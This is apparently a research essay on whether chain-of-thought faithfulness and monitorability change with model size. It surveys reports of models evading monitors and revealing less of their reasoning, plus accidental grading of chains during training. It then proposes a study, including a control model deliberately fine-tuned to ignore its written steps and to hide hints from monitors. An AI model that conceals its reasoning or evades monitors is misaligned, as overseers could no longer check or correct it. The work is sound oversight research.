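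How much this contributed to Astra's lower monitorability is disputed. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the technique makes the model reveal less of its thinking. The Stack reported that OpenAI was confident architectural changes hadn't caused the drop, and that the company associated it instead with Astra's greater ability to work without verbalising. OpenAI's November finding that some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning doesn't contradict this, because Astra's change may have been too small to matter much. Settling the question would require training the same model without the change, which only OpenAI can do.

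Changes in the training recipe have already upset one trend. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability rose with size in two families of open-weight models, though less so at the larger sizes. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* adds that reinforcement learning cut controllability by more than a factor of ten in the same research. By November, OpenAI was reporting that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, whereas anyone extending the earlier trend would have expected further reinforcement learning to keep it low. The earlier finding may have been a poor guide to the later one because the two concern different models and forms of training.

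Changes in training recipe can also raise monitorability. If a developer applied the monitorability training of Anwar and colleagues only to its newest and largest model, monitorability could rise with model size because of that training alone.

### Successive products are not a size experiment

thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's successor is better still at evading monitors in some tests. Like Astra's own drop in monitorability, this can't tell us the effect of size, because a developer may change the architecture, the training and the default amount of reasoning between products without disclosing whether the model got bigger at all. MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark used to relate capability to monitorability, has the same limit when it compares models whose training differs.

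Some differences in how models are trained are accidental. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how, during some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models, the models that assigned rewards could see the chains of thought. Anthropic made the same mistake with several models, including Mythos and Opus 4.6. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. But letting chains of thought influence rewards still changes a model's training, and outsiders couldn't have corrected for this before the companies disclosed it.

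### What outsiders can't test

Researchers can't place a closed model on a size axis without its parameter count. Price and speed are poor substitutes because both also depend on hardware and on how many parameters are active.

Many developers also hide a model's full reasoning or show only a summary. When only a summary is available, a disclosure test measures the summariser as well as the model. If 80% of chains mention a hint and the summariser keeps 70% of those mentions, the measured rate is 56%. If the next product's summariser keeps 90%, the rate rises to 72% even though the chains mention the hint just as often.

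The strongest tests of whether a model relies on its chain of thought (CoT) require the experimenter to edit that chain, which closed reasoning models generally don't allow. Some of these models also can't run with reasoning switched off, so outside researchers can't measure their accuracy without CoT. Outside researchers can still add hints to prompts and record which answers change, but this mostly measures how easily a model is swayed.

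Even testers with privileged access face restrictions. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the UK AI Security Institute to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and less comparable. In one simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as the monitor, missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when given only the actions, but 51% when also given the full chain of thought. One possible explanation is that related models share blind spots, but testers couldn't check this without monitors from other model families.

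### What developers could publish

The most useful data developers could release would be faithfulness scores for several model sizes, including the frontier model, all trained with the same recipe. Developers often train smaller models to choose settings for a large run, so they may already have a suitable series. They could keep the parameter counts secret and publish only relative sizes, such as 1, 4, 16 and 64, because the slope of faithfulness against log size depends only on the ratios between sizes.

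draganover calls on every frontier developer to publish how its base models' perplexities relate to their no-CoT time horizons. For this to work across developers, they would need a common text and a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Bits per byte is one:

$$\text{BPB}=\frac{\ell\,T}{n_{\text{bytes}}\ln 2}$$

Suppose one tokenizer splits a million bytes of text into 250,000 tokens and another splits it into 200,000. Log-perplexities of 0.80 and 1.00 then both equal about 0.29 bits per byte, so the two models predict the text equally well. The apparent gap of 0.20 is nearly as large as OpenAI's improvement from GPT-3.5 to the model that scored 0.76. thezvi reports that Microsoft made a direct comparison possible by testing its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's evaluation text, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer. It published a log-perplexity of 0.819.

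When developers change an architecture, they could also publish no-CoT accuracy and reliance on CoT for two small models that differ only in that change. The same comparison before and after each stage of post-training would show at which stage monitorability began to drop. Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, and these results would let others check whether developers had done so.

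Finally, developers could run the interventions that outsiders can't. Researchers would supply the questions and the rules for editing chains, and the developer would report the rate for each model size without revealing the full reasoning. Guan and colleagues have already released most of the datasets in OpenAI's monitorability suite and the code for its metric, so much of the needed material exists. An independent auditor would still need to inspect a sample of the chains, since the developer would otherwise be evaluating its own models without an outside check.

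## What would a complete study look like, and how should its results be read?

A complete study would test two model families at six sizes and two training stages, and score reliance and disclosure separately. The computing would probably cost a few hundred dollars, and checking the results by hand would cost more.

### Models

No two families fit this plan exactly. Qwen2.5, the predecessor of Qwen3, comes closest. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists seven sizes with a shared vocabulary, each as a base and an instruction-tuned model, and the study would use the six from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Qwen3 has six dense sizes, but the largest has no public base model, which leaves five. The sixth size would be Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with a public base version. It would appear in the plots but not in the fitted slopes.

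These are the 24 main checkpoints. The same team trained both families, so a trend in both could still come from one developer's choices. OLMo 2 provides a check from another developer. It has only four sizes, but *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists base, supervised, preference-tuned and final versions of each. The study would run the base and final versions, which adds eight checkpoints. It should also record the exact snapshot of every checkpoint, as that paper does.

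Qwen2.5 can also be used to test the effect of depth, since its 3-billion-parameter model has 36 layers and its 7-billion-parameter model has 28. If depth matters more than parameter count, these two models should deviate from the trend across model sizes in opposite directions.

Thinking mode stays off in the main run. The base and post-trained versions of a model get the same sampling settings, as in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), which compares 14 such pairs.

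### Tasks and conditions

Each task type has five difficulty levels with 300 questions each, which makes 4,500 questions.

| Task type | Levels |
|---|---|
| Box swaps | 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 swaps |
| Sums with a running total | 3, 4, 6, 8 and 16 numbers |
| Exam questions | Five ranges of no-CoT accuracy, estimated in the pilot and recalculated for each model |

Every model answers every question under four conditions, with the same three worked examples in the prompt:

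| Condition | What the model does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No chain | Gives only the answer | No-CoT accuracy |
| Chain | Reasons, then answers | Accuracy with a chain, and how often a correct start leads to a correct finish |
| Edited chain | Continues from its own chain after one step has changed | Follows-edit rate |
| Hint | Reasons about a question with a note that points to a wrong answer | How often hints work, and what the chain discloses |

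This comes to 18,000 generations per checkpoint and 432,000 in all.

In the box and sum tasks, three in five edits are made with exactly one step remaining, however long the problem is. Another one in five is made in the middle of the chain, because late steps may matter less. According to Basu and Chakraborty, Ye and colleagues found that a step's influence vanishes 70–85% of the way through a chain. The remaining fifth are paraphrases, which should not change the answer. For exam questions, another language model rewrites a middle sentence to support one particular wrong option, and only that option counts as following the edit.

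### Pilot checks

A pilot with 50 questions per level would show which combinations of model and task are usable. The thresholds below are judgement calls, so researchers should fix them in advance:

- At least 95% of outputs are readable in every condition.
- At least half the chains are correct up to the point of the edit, which is the threshold Xin used.
- No-CoT accuracy is clearly above guessing on the easiest level and below 80% on the hardest.
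- Hints change at least 10% of answers. If they don't, the researchers try a stronger hint.

Some small models will fail. Judging by Xin's results, Qwen3's 0.6-billion-parameter base model would probably fail on box swaps, so the study would use it only for the other tasks. If fewer than five dense sizes in a family pass on a task, the study should plot the family's results on that task without claiming a trend.

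### A model with chains known to be unfaithful

Researchers also need a positive control, a model whose chains of thought they have deliberately made unfaithful. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) built three such models by fine-tuning Olmo 3 7B Think on 5,000 examples per task. One wrote its reasoning after the prompt had given it the answer, another wrote its steps in a code, and the third wrote about an unrelated problem before answering the real one.

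They then removed each chain, paraphrased it or replaced it with irrelevant text. Removal detected the model that had the answer in advance, paraphrasing detected the one that wrote in code, and replacement detected the one that wrote unrelated reasoning. An unfaithful model can therefore pass some tests, so a study needs a control with the faults that its measures are meant to detect.

The model with the answer in its prompt is also an easy case. The prompt still contains the answer at test time, so even an untrained model could answer without the chain of thought.

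The removal score has a further problem for comparisons of size. If $p_c$ is the probability of the model's answer after its chain and $p_0$ is the probability without one, the score is

$$\mathrm{Nec}=\frac{\log p_c-\log p_0}{-(\log p_c+\log p_0)}$$

Suppose removing the chain lowers one model's probability from 99% to 90% and another's from 80% to 10%. Their scores are nearly equal, at 0.83 and 0.82, although the second model lost far more. Larger models are often more confident, so this score could make them appear to need their chains as much as smaller models do, even when they barely need them. The plain difference in probability avoids this problem, since it is 9 percentage points for the first model and 70 for the second.

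A suitable control for this study would ignore its written steps and conceal hints:

1. Take 900 of the study's questions, 60 from each level, and train a copy of a model to give the correct answers without a chain.
2. Train it further on chains that contain a wrong step but still end in the correct answer.
3. Add prompts with hints, where the chain argues for the hinted answer and never mentions the hint.
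4. Train a second copy on the same number of correct chains for other questions, to show what fine-tuning does by itself.
5. Test both copies on the 900 questions with new edits and new hints.

The first copy should answer well without a chain, rarely follow edits to one, and almost never disclose a hint. A monitor should also find it harder to tell when a hint worked on this copy than on the other. The study shouldn't use any measure that fails to separate the two copies.

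The researchers should repeat this with the 1.5-, 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, because a measure that detects the fault at 32 billion parameters but misses it at 1.5 billion can't establish a trend between those sizes. Deliberate faults are also easier to detect than accidental ones, so a harder control would use a model whose chains were optimised against a monitor. Anwar and colleagues name this kind of optimisation as one way training can weaken the link between a chain and a model's behaviour.

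### Scores and planned analysis

The main reliance score compares edited chains with the model's own unedited ones:

$$R_m=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{e_{ml}}{c_{ml}}$$

For model $m$ at difficulty level $l$ (of $L$ levels), $e_{ml}$ is how often the answer follows from the edited step, and $c_{ml}$ is how often the model finishes correctly from the same point in an unedited chain. Both count only chains that were correct up to that point. A model that follows 76% of edits and finishes 84% of unedited chains correctly scores 0.76/0.84, or about 0.90. When this ratio is near 1, the study can detect a fall but not a rise.

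To measure the total effect of size, the researchers compare the models' $R_m$ on the same questions. To measure the direct effect, they compare $R_m$ at the same no-CoT accuracy, for example 25%. If a model's no-CoT accuracy is 40% on two swaps and 10% on three, they average its $R_m$ at those two lengths, because 25% is halfway between 40% and 10%. They should check that the models also have similar accuracy with a chain.

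To measure disclosure, the researchers run some questions repeatedly. After the main run, they choose 300 questions on which hints often worked across the models, and every model answers each one 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. They then apply the cross-fit filter that Guan and colleagues released, with the same minimum for reporting a score. The main disclosure score comes from a judge that checks for dependence on the hint, and a second judge checks for any mention of it. Where possible, the researchers compare the models on questions that pass the filter for every model.

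To measure monitorability, the study has to use the same monitors throughout. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) used Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B to score each of its models before and after training, and this study could use the same three. The monitors should also read chains in which the hint had no effect, so that the scores account for false alarms. If larger Qwen models score as more monitorable only with the Qwen monitor, the likely reason is that the monitor and the models come from the same family.

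The researchers register two main tests after the pilot, one for reliance at matched difficulty and one for disclosure. Each test fits a single slope to the 11 dense base models, with a separate intercept for each model family. If scores scatter by 5 points around the line, the smallest statistically significant slope is about 6 points per tenfold increase in model size. The true slope must be about 9 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The smallest slope that matters in practice is a judgement, and 10 points would be a reasonable choice. The slopes for each family, the post-trained models and the hierarchical model serve as checks.

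### What it would cost

A model with $N$ active parameters does about $2N$ arithmetic operations for each token it reads or writes. The estimate assumes prompts of 600 tokens, chains of thought of 400 and direct answers of 10. In the edited condition, the model reads another 200 tokens and writes 200. Each question takes about 3,600 tokens over the four conditions, which comes to about 16 million tokens per checkpoint.

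The other assumptions are a processor that sustains 50 trillion operations per second, a price of $2 an hour, and 1,000 chains of 1,200 tokens each per checkpoint for the three monitors.

| Part of the study | Amount | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 72,000 generations | 5 |
| Main run | 432,000 generations | 32 |
| Repeated hint runs | 432,000 generations | 36 |
| Monitoring | 24,000 chains, three monitors | 34 |
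| Positive control | Six fine-tuned copies and their tests | 16 |
| OLMo 2, all of the above except the control | Eight checkpoints | 55 |
| Total | | About 180 |

That is roughly $360, and it would still be under $4,000 if the processors ran ten times slower. Monitoring makes up a large share of the total because the monitors are bigger than most of the models whose chains they check. Running them on every chain from the main run's chain and hint conditions would take about 310 GPU-hours, nearly ten times as long as generating the answers.

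Human checks take longer than they appear to in the table. If two people each check 50 chains per main checkpoint, at two minutes per chain, they need 80 hours in total.

Turning on thinking mode for the six post-trained Qwen3 models, with chains of about 8,000 tokens, would add about 31 GPU-hours to the main run. This extension would be useful but is the first thing to leave out.

Next, researchers on a small budget should cut the number of questions. Going from 300 per level to 100 saves two thirds of the main run and raises the scatter in a task's overall score only from about 5.0 to 5.3 points, but the groups used to match difficulty would be less precise. After that, they could drop one monitor. Even a much smaller version of the study can be informative. Xin ran 7,200 generations per model on a single 16-gigabyte processor, with software that resumed after interruptions.

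Dropping model sizes is a poor way to save computing. Leaving out the 32-billion-parameter models would cut Qwen2.5's computing by more than half, but it would raise the smallest slope that could reach significance in that family from about 9 points to 14. Adding the 72-billion-parameter models would lower it to about 7, though they would need more computing than the other six sizes combined. The study also needs the base models, the no-chain condition, the positive control and the human checks, because its main conclusions depend on them.

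If money is left over, the most useful addition is to compare a small and a large model at each stage of post-training. The Tülu 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, used in the preregistered study *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), are suitable because both start from Llama 3.1, share a post-training recipe, and have four released stages. Two sizes can't establish a trend, but comparing them could show at which stage a difference first appears.

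### How to read the results

| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| Reliance falls on fixed tasks but not at matched difficulty | Larger models find more of these questions easy. On questions that are equally hard for them, they use the chain as much as small models do. |
| Reliance falls at both | Something besides no-CoT ability lowers reliance. Check depth first, then whether the positive control worked equally well at each size. |
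| Reliance rises at both | Larger models make more use of their steps, at least in this range of sizes. Check first that they aren't just better at using a chain. |
| Reliance and disclosure move in opposite directions | There is no single trend in faithfulness. Rising reliance with falling disclosure means that the steps matter more while the chain conceals more of what influenced them. |
| The trend appears in one family only | The training recipe probably matters. OLMo 2 can show whether the trend occurs elsewhere, but not which part of the recipe caused it. |
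| The trend appears across all checkpoints but vanishes within one training stage | The other stage produces it. If only post-trained models show it, post-training is the likely cause, and in Qwen3 that includes distillation. |
| No slope is significant | This is evidence against an important trend only if the whole 95% interval lies between −10 and 10 points. |

Comparing answers from the chain and no-chain conditions also gives the same-answer rate. If this rate rises with model size while $R_m$ stays level, larger models need the chain less often but still follow it.

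The study should also state in advance what would count against each prediction about size.

One prediction is that written steps lose their influence once a model can solve a task internally. This prediction would be doubtful if no-CoT accuracy on a fixed task rose by 20 points or more between the smallest and largest models, while the interval for $R_m$ excluded a fall of 10 points per tenfold increase in size. In that case, the steps would have kept their influence even though the largest models no longer needed them.

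The opposite prediction is that larger models depend more on their reasoning steps in long problems. If the follows-edit rate rose but $R_m$ did not, that would count against this prediction.

A third prediction is that disclosure depends mainly on training. The results would count against this if the slope were at least 10 points in both families and at both stages, and the differences between stages at a fixed size were smaller.

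If the lowest point of the V-shape falls at the same model size on every difficulty level, that would count against Lanham and colleagues' explanation for the shape. With six model sizes, though, this test can only be exploratory.

### What a perfect result would leave open

Even if every check passed, the study couldn't rule out computation that the chain of thought doesn't show. The researchers also chose which hints to test, so a high disclosure rate is only weak evidence that the model discloses other influences.

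The results would also be least certain for the weakest models. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that metric-based detection of unfaithfulness fails when models answer incorrectly, and small models do so more often. Reporting scores separately for right and wrong answers would show how much of the trend depends on the wrong ones, but wouldn't make the metrics more accurate on them.

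Interventions can also disturb some models more than others. Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained heavily on one format may react strongly to a missing or altered chain because the text is unfamiliar. The paraphrases partly check for this, but they can't reproduce the unfamiliarity of a missing chain.

Finally, the study could attribute a trend only to the way these developers varied size. Its results would apply to models of up to 32 billion parameters that write short chains, and extending them to frontier models would need separate evidence. Liu and colleagues note that their measures would not apply to a model that reasons in its internal activations instead of in text, and neither would any of the edits in this protocol.
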